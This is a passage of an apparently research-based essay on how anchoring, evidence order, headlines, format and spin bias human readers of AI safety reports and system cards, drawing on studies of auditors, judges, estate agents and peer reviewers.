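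Placing the number a little earlier in a document is unlikely to reduce anchoring. In the metastudy, a page break between the anchor and the estimate and rewards for accuracy each had little or no effect, although *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found smaller anchoring effects in studies that offered incentives. A system card may have hundreds of pages between its summary and its last test result, a much longer delay than a page break, but the reader can turn back to the summary.

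### Estate agents, judges and auditors

Anchors can sway even experts, who have other knowledge to rely on. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested this with estate agents in Tucson, Arizona. The agents toured a house and received ten-page information packets that were identical except for the listing price. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The anchoring index was 0.41, compared with 0.48 for students who did the same task. Only about one agent in ten named the listing price as one of their three main considerations.

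A listing price is informative, because the seller and the seller's agent know something about the house. Some of the agents' shift toward the listing price may therefore have been reasonable, even if they didn't notice it or didn't want to admit it.

That defence does not apply when the number comes from a throw of dice. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich and colleagues asked German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter. The participants set the prosecutor's demand by throwing a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to total 3 or 9. Sentences averaged 5.3 months among those who threw a 3 and 7.8 months among those who threw a 9. This experiment had only 52 participants, and the two others in the paper had 42 and 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the experiment with 39 people, where the researchers told participants that the demand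 was random, the effect was only just statistically significant.

In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment that used a less obviously random number. A computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded a sentence of either 12 or 34 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered the lower one. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie found that misleading numbers also affected more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Both studies used hypothetical cases.

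Auditors are a closer comparison for external reviewers, because both check a company's claims about itself. In 1981, Edward Joyce and Gary Biddle asked auditors how many companies in every 1,000 had significant fraud by senior management. Before the auditors answered, one group was asked whether the number was more than 10, and another whether it was more than 200. The first group's average estimate was 16.5, and the second group's was 43.1.

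| Who made the estimate | Anchors | Typical estimates | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who saw the wheel of fortune | 10% and 65% | 25% and 45% | 0.36 |
| Estate agents | $65,900 and $83,900 | $67,811 and $75,190 | 0.41 |
| Judges, after a student's demand | 12 and 34 months | almost 8 months apart | about 0.36 |
| Legal professionals, after throwing dice | 3 and 9 months | 5.3 and 7.8 months | 0.42 |
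| Auditors | 10 and 200 per 1,000 | 16.5 and 43.1 per 1,000 | 0.14 |

The auditors' index is low partly because the high anchor was so far from a believable answer. Their estimates still differed by a factor of 2.6 after anchors that differed by a factor of 20. An index calculated from the logarithms of the same figures, which measures ratios instead of differences, is 0.32. Ratios are often the better measure for rare disasters, because a 1% chance of catastrophe is ten times as large as a 0.1% chance even though the difference is less than one percentage point.

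In 1982, William Kinney and Wilfred Uecker studied a number that auditors see in almost every job: the client's own unaudited figure. Auditors received audited results from earlier years and an unaudited figure for the current year, then chose the range of values they would accept without further investigation. The range moved toward the client's figure. This is a serious problem for an audit, because a misstated figure can shift the very limits that are supposed to catch it. (Auditors also respond to the order in which they receive evidence, which the next section discusses.)

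Expertise may still weaken anchoring a little. In the meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues, high and low anchors produced a gap of 0.84 standard deviations among legal professionals and 0.94 among other people. In studies with a no-anchor group, the effects were 0.49 and 0.64. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the professionals included law students. There were also signs of publication bias. The overall effect remained substantial after correcting for it, falling from 0.91 to 0.62 in the high-versus-low studies and from 0.58 to 0.40 in those with a no-anchor group.

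Choosing reviewers who naturally resist anchors is not a practical alternative. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that existing methods cannot reliably measure how susceptible an individual is.

### The peer-review trial

The most prominent counter-evidence on expert reviewers comes from *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023). In a randomized trial with 108 computer science researchers, most of them PhD students, Liu and colleagues tested whether reviewers stick too closely to their own first scores when new information shows that a paper is better than they thought.

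Each participant reviewed the same fake paper about a tool for detecting untrustworthy products on shopping websites. The control group saw an animated graph in which the tool improved a rating by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. The other group saw only the first frame, which showed an improvement of 0.02. After these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews. Because the experimenter blamed the website, reviewers had no reason to punish the paper's authors. Without anchoring, the revised scores should have matched those of the control group.

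The reviewers' average scores ended close to the control group's. On a ten-point scale for the paper overall, their average rose from 5.52 to 5.91, closing about three quarters of the gap to the control group's 6.04. On a four-point scale for the quality of the paper's evidence, it rose from 1.91 to 2.39, slightly above the control group's 2.35. Neither remaining difference was close to statistical significance.

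However, the trial was too small to rule out anchoring. Liu and colleagues measured the difference between groups as the probability that a random control reviewer would give a higher score than a random reviewer from the other group, with ties split evenly, so 0.50 means no difference. For the overall score, this probability was 0.59 before the revision and 0.50 afterwards. But the 95% confidence interval for the second figure, 0.40 to 0.61, also includes 0.59, so the result is compatible both with no anchoring and with reviewers not adjusting their overall scores at all.

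The corrected graph improved the overall score by only about half a point, while individual reviewers' scores varied widely. Liu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 0.25 points. A rough calculation from the variation they recorded suggests that, with 54 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points. Even if the reviewers had not changed any of their overall scores, the chance of detecting anchoring would have been only slightly above 50%.

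The evidence-quality scores are more informative. The probability fell from 0.64 to 0.49 (interval 0.38 to 0.59), so these reviewers clearly adjusted. But their adjustment could have been well short of complete without the trial detecting it.

An exploratory comparison suggests that less confident reviewers might be more prone to anchoring. The revised and control scores both averaged 6.00 among the 41 more confident reviewers in each group, but averaged 5.62 and 6.15 respectively among the 13 less confident ones. Thirteen people are far too few to establish a difference, but the 1,968-person metastudy also found less anchoring among people who thought they knew more about the subject. If this carries over to AI, anchoring could be strongest for new kinds of risk, where even specialists are unsure what estimate is reasonable.

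### The closest match to a safety reviewer

The anchor in the peer-review trial was the reviewer's own score. METR was in a similar position when Anthropic revised a risk report in response to its comments, and METR had to decide how far to revise its criticisms. The trial is a poor match for a reviewer who reads the developer's risk estimate before forming one. Other peer-review studies have tested whether someone else's opinion influences reviewers, and their results are mixed. Liu and colleagues mention a study in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious colleagues. They also mention a trial at a machine learning conference that found no evidence of reviewers following one another in discussion.

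Kinney and Uecker's auditors are probably the closest match to a reviewer who sees a developer's estimate. They received a figure from the organization they were checking, which had inside knowledge and an interest in the outcome, and they had other evidence to compare it with. The estate agents are the next closest, since they inspected the house themselves but also saw a price from an interested party. The wheel and dice experiments provide stronger evidence that anchoring can be an error, but they are less useful for predicting how much a developer's estimate would influence a reviewer.

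Auditors can trace many figures back to invoices and bank records, but safety reviewers can't look up the true probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, which probably makes them more susceptible to anchoring. On the other hand, METR's reviewers worked as a team, questioned the developer's staff, and had much more time than participants in a typical experiment. These experiments also tested numbers, while developers often express risk in words such as "very low".

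A reviewer who makes an estimate before seeing the developer's could still be pulled toward the developer's number. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, participants answered questions on their own, then saw an anchor and answered again. They changed their answers by 21.4% on average. But writing down a first estimate would at least give the reviewer a record of how far they moved after seeing the developer's number.

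## Does the first or the last finding carry more weight?

A reviewer who writes down a first estimate still has to revise it while reading the findings. In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed an equation, called the belief-adjustment model, for how people do this. Accounting researchers have since tested it on hundreds of auditors, who, like safety reviewers, weigh good and bad findings about someone else's organisation. In most of these experiments, the auditors gave more weight to what they read last. But the case files were short, and the model predicts that people reading long ones will give more weight to what they read first.

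### The belief-adjustment model

The model treats a belief as a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a system is safe. Each new finding changes the belief as follows:

S_k = S_(k-1) + w_k [s(x_k) − R]

Here x_k is the k-th finding, and S_(k-1) and S_k are the reader's beliefs just before and just after reading it. The term s(x_k) is how strong the finding seems to the reader, R is the reference point they compare it with, and w_k is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how far the belief moves.

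R depends on how the reader treats the evidence. In the evaluation mode, the reader asks only whether a finding counts for or against the claim. R is 0, the strength of a finding runs from −1 to +1, and any favourable finding makes the reader more confident. In the estimation mode, the reader treats each finding as an estimate of the right answer. R is the reader's current belief, which moves toward that estimate. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that a model is safe, then reads a mildly reassuring test that would suggest 70% on its own. The test raises the reviewer's confidence in the evaluation mode and lowers it in the estimation mode.

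The weight w_k depends on what the reader already believes, S_(k-1). For a bad finding (one where s(x_k) is below R), w_k = α × S_(k-1). For a good one, w_k = β × (1 − S_(k-1)). The constants α and β are the reader's sensitivity to bad and good findings, and they also run from 0 to 1.

A bad finding therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and a good finding has the most effect on a pessimistic reader. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, makes the same prediction in terms of anchors: the larger the anchor, the greater the impact of the same contrary information. The anchor in this model is the reader's current belief, which may or may not come from a number in the report.

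Suppose a reader in the evaluation mode starts with a belief in safety of 0.5 and has full sensitivity to both kinds of evidence, so that α and β are both 1. One finding, perhaps a high refusal rate, has a strength of +0.5. Another, perhaps an episode of deception, has a strength of −0.5. If the good news comes first, the reader's belief changes like this:

0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.75

0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375

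If the bad news comes first, it changes like this:

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

0.25 + (1 − 0.25) × 0.5 = 0.625

In the belief-adjustment model, a reader who sees the good finding first ends up 37.5% confident that the system is safe, while one who sees the bad finding first ends up 62.5% confident. A Bayesian reader who would go from 50% to 75% on the good finding alone, and from 50% to 25% on the bad one alone, would end at 50% in either order. When the bad finding comes second, it lowers the Bayesian reader's confidence by 25 points, compared with 37.5 points in the belief-adjustment model.

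With one good and one bad finding, the gap between the two orders is α × β × the sizes of the two strengths, which here is 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The gap doesn't depend on the starting belief, so an optimist and a pessimist should show the same order effect. It shrinks quickly for less sensitive readers, to only 5 points if α and β are both 0.45, and grows with more findings on each side. Two good findings followed by two bad ones would leave the fully sensitive reader at 22%, and the reverse order at 78%.

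The starting belief still affects where the reader ends up, but less with each finding. If a reassuring headline raised the starting belief from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example, the final belief would be only 0.05 higher in either order. So the model implies that a headline should have little lasting effect on people who update carefully on mixed evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the Tucson estate agents, who were anchored despite having plenty of other evidence about the house.

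### One judgment or many

Some readers give a judgment after each finding (the step-by-step response mode), while others give a single judgment after reading everything (the end-of-sequence mode). Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that step-by-step readers would show recency, for the reason in the worked example.

Readers who give one judgment at the end can combine all the findings and adjust their belief once. If the task is easy, the model predicts primacy, because the early findings help set the starting point. If the findings are complicated or the task is unfamiliar, holding everything in mind takes too much effort. Readers then update as they go, even without being asked, which again leads to recency.

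When a series of findings is long, the early ones should carry more weight in both response modes. Pietsch and Messier (2017), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, say this is because readers get tired and pay less attention, and because they become more committed to what they already believe as each new finding makes up a smaller share of everything they have read.

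| Evidence | Judgment after each finding | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Pull toward primacy | Pull toward primacy |

A system card with hundreds of technical pages belongs in the bottom row. If a release committee read it from beginning to end and then voted, the model would predict that the early chapters carry more weight. But an executive who reads only a two-page summary is reading a short, complex series, in which the last items should count for more. An external reviewer who rates the developer's claims one at a time, as METR did, is closer to the step-by-step mode. The same card could therefore produce opposite order effects in different readers.

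### Tests on auditors

Alison and Robert Ashton began this line of research with *Sequential Belief Revision in Auditing* (1988), which reported five experiments in deliberately simple settings. How far auditors revised their beliefs depended on the order of the evidence and on whether it arrived piece by piece or all together.

Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, used more realistic cases in four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. Order made no significant difference when the evidence was all good or all bad. This fits the evaluation mode, in which the contrast effects cancel out unless good and bad findings are mixed. With two mixed findings, auditors who gave a judgment after each one showed recency, but those who gave a single judgment at the end did not. With four, both groups showed recency, so waiting until the end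 to judge apparently no longer prevented it, even though the file was still very short.

In *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996) asked 57 auditors how strongly they believed that a company's internal controls could prevent material errors. The auditors read two positive and two negative pieces of evidence, in one of two orders, and revised their belief after each piece. They too gave more weight to the later evidence. AI safety evaluators often face a similar task when they judge whether a set of safeguards will stop serious misuse.

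Several other experiments used a "going concern" assessment, in which the auditor judges whether a troubled company can stay in business for the next year. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, based their case on a real audit and gave it to 253 auditors from one large firm in Germany, who had more than 11 years of experience on average. In one experiment, 161 auditors read four findings and estimated the company's chance of survival after each. In the other, 92 read eight longer findings and gave a new estimate only at the end. In both experiments, the estimates differed by about 12 percentage points between the two orders of findings.

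Koch and colleagues also looked for the contrast effect directly by comparing how much the same good news raised auditors' estimates when it came before the bad news and when it came after. Among auditors who scored low on a questionnaire about how sceptically they examine evidence, the good news added 21.6 points when it came first and 30.3 when it came last.

The gap was larger in a Spanish study, *El modelo de revisión de creencias como aproximación psicológica a la formación* (Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez, 2005). In it, 81 auditors and 104 postgraduate auditing students read the accounts of a fictional drinks company that was losing money, and were told that outside experts put its chance of survival at 45%. They then read two findings that made survival look less likely and two that made it look more likely, and gave a new estimate after each finding.

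| Participants | Findings | New estimates | Change with bad news last | Change with good news last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 161 German auditors | 4 | After each finding | −4.0 | +8.4 | 12.4 |
| 92 German auditors | 8 | At the end | −10.9 | +0.8 | 11.7 |
| 81 Spanish auditors | 4 | After each finding | −16.3 | +6.2 | 22.5 |
| 104 Spanish postgraduates | 4 | After each finding | −21.0 | +11.5 | 32.5 |

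The changes are in percentage points, measured from the experts' 45% for the Spanish participants. Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez instead measured the change from the estimate people gave after the first finding, which gives a gap of 35 points for the auditors. That exaggerates the order effect, because the first finding was good for one group and bad for the other. Even readers who ignored order would then have changed their estimates by different amounts.

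The Spanish study also provides a rough check on the equation. The auditors' estimated sensitivities were 0.43 for bad findings and 0.45 for good ones in the survival version of the task, and 0.30 and 0.33 in the failure version. Participants rated the relevance of the bad findings at 7.0 out of 10 on average and the good ones at 5.7. If a rating of 10 counts as a strength of 1, the model implies an average gap of between 17 and 18 points, somewhat less than the auditors' 22.5. The sensitivities come from the same data, so this is not an independent test, and the model explained only about 46% of the variation in how far people revised their estimates.

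Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez expected auditors to be "sceptics", with a high sensitivity to bad news (α) and a low sensitivity to good news (β), because professional standards ask them to be alert to bad news. They found no reliable difference between the two sensitivities. Bad news still carried more weight because participants considered it more relevant. In some other studies auditors were more sensitive to bad news, and in others to good news, so it would be unwise to assume that a safety reviewer leans either way.

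### From beliefs to audit reports

An order effect on an auditor's estimate doesn't necessarily change the report they issue. The Spanish participants finally chose between a clean report, a qualified report (which states a reservation about the company's survival), and a disclaimer (in which the auditor declines to give an opinion). The qualified report was chosen by 36 of the 42 auditors who read the bad news last (86%) and 34 of the 39 who read it first (87%), even though the two groups' estimates of survival were 22 points apart.

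Order affected only the auditors' most and least severe choices. Five auditors issued a disclaimer and one issued a clean report when the bad news came last, compared with one disclaimer and four clean reports when it came first. On a three-point scale of severity, this difference was statistically significant only after the researchers combined the two versions of the task. The postgraduates' choices shifted more. Only 1 of 42 issued a clean report when the bad news came last, compared with 13 of 62 when it came first.

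The auditors' middle option may have kept most of the order effect from reaching their decisions. A release committee often has one too, such as releasing a model with extra safeguards or to fewer customers. If it works the same way there, order might change how worried the members are without often changing the outcome. Order would be more likely to change the decision of a committee that could only approve or reject the release.

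Other going-concern experiments had mixed results on whether order affects auditors' decisions. Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez describe one by Stephen Asare (1992) in which auditors who read the negative evidence last were more likely to issue a qualified report. In another, by William Messier (1992), order affected auditors' estimates of the company's survival but not their stated probability of issuing a qualified report. Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez suggest the results may differ because Asare asked for a choice and Messier asked for a probability.

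Legal studies also disagree about whether order changes decisions. Order affected the verdicts in Qiao and Lagnado's criminal case. In an experiment they cite by Maegherman and colleagues (2022), it affected the perceived likelihood of guilt but not the conviction rate. The evidence that order changes people's estimates is much more consistent than the evidence that it changes their decisions.

### Where the model fails

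The model's predictions are most reliable when people judge each finding as it arrives. They are less reliable when people make a single judgment at the end, as most readers of a safety report would.

Hogarth and Einhorn's model would class a criminal case with eight pieces of evidence as short but complex, and so predicts recency whether people give a judgment after each piece or only at the end. Qiao and Lagnado found no recency among people who judged each side's evidence as a set. In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the other side's as a set. On average, they put the probability of guilt at 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recency seems to have depended on people judging the later evidence piece by piece.

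Qiao and Lagnado think that people who judge the evidence as a whole may build a story that explains it, in which case coherence matters more than order. They also say their task may have been too easy to make people update as they read. Audit research gives this second explanation some support. In *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (1993), Jane Kennedy gave auditors and MBA students eight findings and asked for one judgment at the end. Only the students showed recency. Koch and colleagues, who also asked for one judgment at the end but did find recency among auditors, point out that Kennedy's findings averaged 13 words each and came with no background story, while theirs averaged 73 words and came with a long one. Findings in system cards can be even longer, with a single one running to several pages.

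Kennedy's result is often counted as a success for the model because the task was familiar to the auditors and unfamiliar to the students. The success is only partial, because for a short, simple series with one judgment at the end, the model predicts primacy, not merely an absence of recency.

The prediction that long series produce primacy has done worse. Pietsch and Messier cite three experiments in which amateur investors read a long series of company news and showed recency instead. Pietsch and Messier suggest that the items were too simple to tire anyone. Morton (1993), in *Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments*, tested short and long series on 85 experienced auditors and 50 undergraduates. Morton had extended the model so that people who are more confident in a belief resist changing it more, which would produce primacy. The extended model's predictions held for the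 students but not for the auditors, who showed recency where they showed any order effect.

The model predicts that readers of a long system card will give more weight to its early findings. The few experiments with long series mostly suggest that later items carry more weight, but none used a document nearly as long as a system card. It would be a mistake for a developer to assume that a warning near the end will get extra attention, or for a critic to assume that it will get none.

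Even the prediction about consistent evidence is in doubt. In the audit experiments, order made no difference when all the findings pointed the same way. Three years later, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues, 1993) reported that the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart two findings were in strength, whether or not they pointed the same way. This may be because participants averaged the findings, as in the estimation mode, when the task called for the evaluation mode. A reader who averages a very good result and a mildly good one will be less impressed if the mildly good one comes last. If so, the order of results in a safety report could matter even when the system passed every test.

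### Experience and training

Safety reviewers are specialists, so it matters whether experience removes the order effect. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found that more experienced auditors showed less recency. They also tested auditors' reviews of judgments by subordinates who had already been swayed by order. They expected the reviewer's experience to affect how much recency remained after the review, but found only weak support for this.

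Most of the other evidence is less encouraging. Jensen and colleagues found that recency was no smaller among the more experienced of their 57 auditors. Among the Spanish participants, neither professional registration nor years of experience explained how far people revised their estimates, although the gap was larger among students. Welch, Reed and Strawser found that order influenced both experienced and inexperienced auditors of American defence contracts. In Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts's *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, order affected experienced tax advisers but not inexperienced ones, who responded instead to what the client wanted.

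The kind of experience may matter more than the amount. Among the German auditors, general demographic factors made no difference to recency, but auditors who knew the client's industry, steel, showed less recency. If this carries over, a reviewer who has tested many models for biological risks might resist order effects in a biology chapter but not in a chapter on deception.

Training does not seem to eliminate recency effects either. Tubbs and colleagues found that they persisted even after participants were trained to understand the task and assess the evidence. In the three experiments in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision*, people classified aircraft as hostile or commercial from two clues and found out after each answer whether they were right. They still gave too much weight to the second clue, even with quicker and clearer feedback than safety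 reviewers usually get.

### Accountability and written reasons

Kennedy thought that recency comes from a lack of effort, because updating while reading is easier than considering all the evidence together. If so, making people work harder should reduce it. She told some participants that a supervisory committee would examine their answers and could ask them to justify each one, and had them sign their questionnaires. Some learned this before reading the evidence, and others after reading it but before giving their judgment. Accountability reduced recency among the students but made no difference to the auditors, who had shown none to begin with.

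Barry Cushing and Sunita Ahlawat tested a similar remedy in *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment* (1996). They told half of the auditors in their study to write a memo explaining their decision on whether to qualify the report. The recency effect was strong among the auditors who didn't have to write a memo and not statistically significant among those who did. This is probably the most useful result for safety reviews, because a memo takes little effort and the participants were professionals. However, the memo may have left some recency effect in place, and these auditors knew about it before they decided. A justification written after a release decision might only defend whatever the order of the evidence had led people to believe.

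The German experiments weakly support the effort explanation. When auditors gave a judgment after each finding, the gap between orders was 16.5 points among those who scored below the median for sceptical examination of evidence and 7.6 points among those above it. When they gave one judgment at the end, more sceptical auditors reported concentrating harder, and greater concentration was associated with a smaller recency effect. The key result was only marginally significant in both cases.

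Working in a group might also help. Pietsch and Messier cite a 1999 experiment by Ahlawat in which individual auditors showed a recency effect and groups did not. A release committee could benefit too if its members discuss the evidence itself, but perhaps not if they have all read the same summary in the same order beforehand.

External reviewers who publish their reasoning under their organisation's name already have accountability and documentation, which an executive who reads a summary and approves a release by email may lack. But nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain in a review that lasts weeks, and studies rarely test these remedies together. Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, found that most researchers had examined one factor at a time without considering how the factors might interact.

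### Dates and interim scores

Evidence presented last sometimes deserves more weight because it is newer. In *"Order Effects" Revisited*, auditors made a going-concern assessment from either dated or undated evidence. When the dated evidence was presented out of chronological order, auditors took the chronology into account, and the recency effect fell significantly. When it was presented in chronological order, the effect was about as large as with undated evidence.

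System cards can include findings from several versions of a model, as the Mythos Preview card does. If the findings are undated, readers may treat the order of the chapters as the order of events. Readers who know the date and version for each finding can also reasonably give less weight to a fault that the developer has since fixed.

Asking for scores along the way can itself create bias. *The cost of asking* (White, Pothos and Jarrett, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which people saw a pair of contrasting items, such as a trustworthy face and an untrustworthy one. People rated the second item more extremely if they had rated the first than if they had only looked at it. White and colleagues found a similar effect in four workplace survey experiments covering 868 people in 84 organisations. These people were answering separate questions rather than building up a single verdict, but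 a review form that asks for a score after every chapter might still make a bad chapter look worse when it follows a good one.

### Low risk and tight deadlines

Even short audit files don't always produce a recency effect. In *Primacy Effects and the Role of Risk in Auditor Belief-Revision Processes* (1999), Anderson and Maletta found that auditors could give more weight to early evidence when they perceived the risk as low. A likely reason is that people who expect no trouble pay less attention as they read on. A developer's "very low" risk rating at the front of a report could have the same effect on reviewers, leading them to skim the findings near the end.

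Pietsch and Messier argue that moderate time pressure should weaken order effects because it makes people concentrate. Under severe pressure, they argue, people become anxious, fall back on updating as they read, and may start to ignore some of the evidence. That should increase recency when the evidence is short and complex, and strengthen the tendency toward primacy when it is a long series. These predictions come from a review of earlier research, and when Pietsch and Messier wrote it, nobody had tested how time pressure and evidence order interact.

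In a separate experiment, Pietsch and Messier gave amateur investors short, complex company news that mixed good and bad information. Those under more time pressure estimated a lower share price, and fewer of them chose to invest, apparently because they concentrated on the bad news. Other researchers have found that time pressure makes people give more weight to good points, for example when choosing candidates for a university course. One suggestion is that hurried people focus on the negatives when they will bear the consequences themselves and on the positives when someone else will. Both conditions apply to a safety team rushing to meet a launch date, because a failure would hurt the company as well as the public.

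## Do headlines, wording and format change what readers decide?

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tested how much difference a document's length makes when people have to judge an AI system. Their experiment is probably the closest match to reading an AI safety report, although it involved ordinary commercial systems, not frontier models.

### A card or a full report

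The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. They read about two imaginary supermarket systems: a checkout that identifies customers from biometric data such as their faces, and a camera that reads number plates in the car park. They got a full impact assessment report for one system and a card for the other. The card covered the same topics in short phrases and tables, and had a coloured bar showing the system's risk level under the EU AI Act. After reading each document, they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

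| Readers | Time with report | Time with card | Email quality with report | Email quality with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| Compliance experts | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 2.31 | 3.59 |
| Public | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 1.91 | 2.92 |

People finished sooner with the card and wrote emails that scored higher. The higher scores are hard to interpret because the scoring rewarded emails that named several risks and matching remedies. The card listed these side by side in a table, so people could score well by copying from it.

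Bogucka and colleagues measured speed, quality, usability and preference. They did not treat the verdict as an outcome, so the results don't show whether the card made people more or less likely to support a system. People who opposed a system had about 42% lower odds of preferring the card than people who supported one, which hints that format and verdict are related. Opponents may have wanted more detail to back up their objections, or the card may have been better suited to arguing for approval.

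The card also differed from the report in several ways at once, including length, layout and colour. Colour alone could affect how readers judge risk. Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that red makes a risk seem greater and that people struggle to tell whether orange or yellow signals more danger when the two appear together. Their card nevertheless uses dark orange for "high risk" and yellow for "limited risk".

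A shorter document can also make readers suspicious. Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card*, gave non-experts shorter and longer versions of a model card, a standard document describing an AI model. According to Bogucka and colleagues, the non-experts found the longer versions harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. One developer who saw the card in the Bogucka experiment similarly suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture".

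### Choosing between two models

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two AI models for a job, such as producing subtitles for broadcasts. Participants first chose from brief descriptions. They then read about a real incident related to the job and about the risks of both models, and could change their choice. Each person did this twice, once with risk information from the original model cards and once with a structured report that ranked the risks, linked them to particular uses and suggested remedies.

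Most people switched models whichever document they read. Among developers, 82% switched after the structured report and 76% after the original cards, a difference of two people. Among designers, 70% and 62% did, a difference of three people. Media professionals did not switch more often with the structured report.

The format therefore made little difference to people's choices. It is also unclear how much the risk information itself contributed, because Rao and colleagues had told everyone about an incident and invited them to reconsider. The researchers deliberately picked models of similar quality, so neither choice was wrong.

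Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about the risks. Their confidence fell further with the structured report, which Rao and colleagues think encouraged caution, but the extra fall was not statistically significant. The structured report more clearly helped developers and designers explain their choices. A better-organised report might likewise help a release committee write a better memo without changing its decision.

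### The figure a company puts first

Neither experiment isolated the effect of a headline. The best evidence on headlines comes from accounting. Companies often publish their own profit figure, called pro forma earnings, which leaves out some costs that standard accounting rules include. Elliott (2006), in *Are investors influenced by pro forma emphasis and reconciliations in earnings announcements?*, varied how strongly an announcement emphasised this figure. Some versions also had a reconciliation, which shows how to get from the company's figure to the standard one.

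Emphasising the company's figure swayed the judgments and decisions of nonprofessional investors, but merely including the figure did not. A reconciliation reduced the effect. Elliott's further analysis suggests that the effect was unintentional and that investors were not reasoning that management might emphasise the number it considers most informative, which would have been a reasonable inference.

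The 2006 paper *Pro Forma Disclosure and Investor Sophistication* describes Elliott's experiment and an earlier one by Frederickson and Miller, and concludes that the placement of the figures affected less sophisticated investors but not more sophisticated ones. However, Elliott found that professional analysts relied more on the company's own figure when they saw the reconciliation, because it made the figure seem more reliable.

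A safety report could include its own reconciliation, a table showing which results led to the "low risk" headline and how much each one counted. If Elliott's results carry over, the table would lead casual readers to rely less on the headline and specialists to trust it more. That extra trust would be a problem if the table looked more rigorous than the reasoning behind it.

Samadi (2026), in *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports*, argues that the format of a table could make readers overconfident. A single table can put controlled trials, knowledge tests and expert opinions into matching rows, although they support a conclusion in very different ways. OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o gave an overall rating of "medium" because of one category, persuasion. Yet the model's written arguments were more persuasive than professional human writing in only 3 of 12 cases, and were no more persuasive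 overall. Samadi's argument rests on a close reading of the documents, and nobody seems to have tested whether such tables have this effect on readers.

A prominent score can also help people make better decisions. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, gave people tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and let them hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Each system had an accuracy score and a score for the quality of its data. People who saw only the accuracy scores usually avoided the bad systems and made better decisions than people who saw no scores. The benefit shrank when bad systems were very common.

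In another group, people saw both scores and still underused the good systems. They delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating everything, so more information evidently doesn't guarantee good decisions. But the scores in this experiment were honest, and every system had the same types of score, whereas a developer can choose which score to feature. Erlei and colleagues note that sellers have an incentive to reveal favourable information and hide the rest.

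### Favourable spin

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron et al., 2014) tested its effect on 300 clinicians, all of whom had published or run clinical trials or reviewed grants. Each read the abstract of a cancer trial whose main result was not statistically significant. Half saw the original abstract, with its favourably spun conclusion, and half saw a version without the spin.

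Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment as 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. This is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, judging from the published confidence interval. They also rated the trial as somewhat less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong but still thought better of the treatment.

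In January 2026, a similar experiment, *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts*, was inconclusive. Its 190 participants, all clinicians and researchers, read about behavioural treatments for depression. Spin raised their ratings of effectiveness by 0.53 points, but the range of uncertainty just included zero. This does little to contradict the cancer experiment, because the effect was about the same size and the newer experiment had fewer participants to detect it with. By a rough calculation, the effect was slightly over a quarter of a standard deviation.

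Stronger evidence that professionals can resist spin comes from *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019), a trial with 567 Japanese primary care doctors. The researchers included the study's main result in every abstract so that the doctors could check the conclusion against it. They concluded that the doctors judged the conclusion's validity soundly whether or not it was overstated. But 44% of those who read an overstated conclusion still gave it at least 5 out of 10 for validity, compared with nearly 60% of those who read an accurate one.

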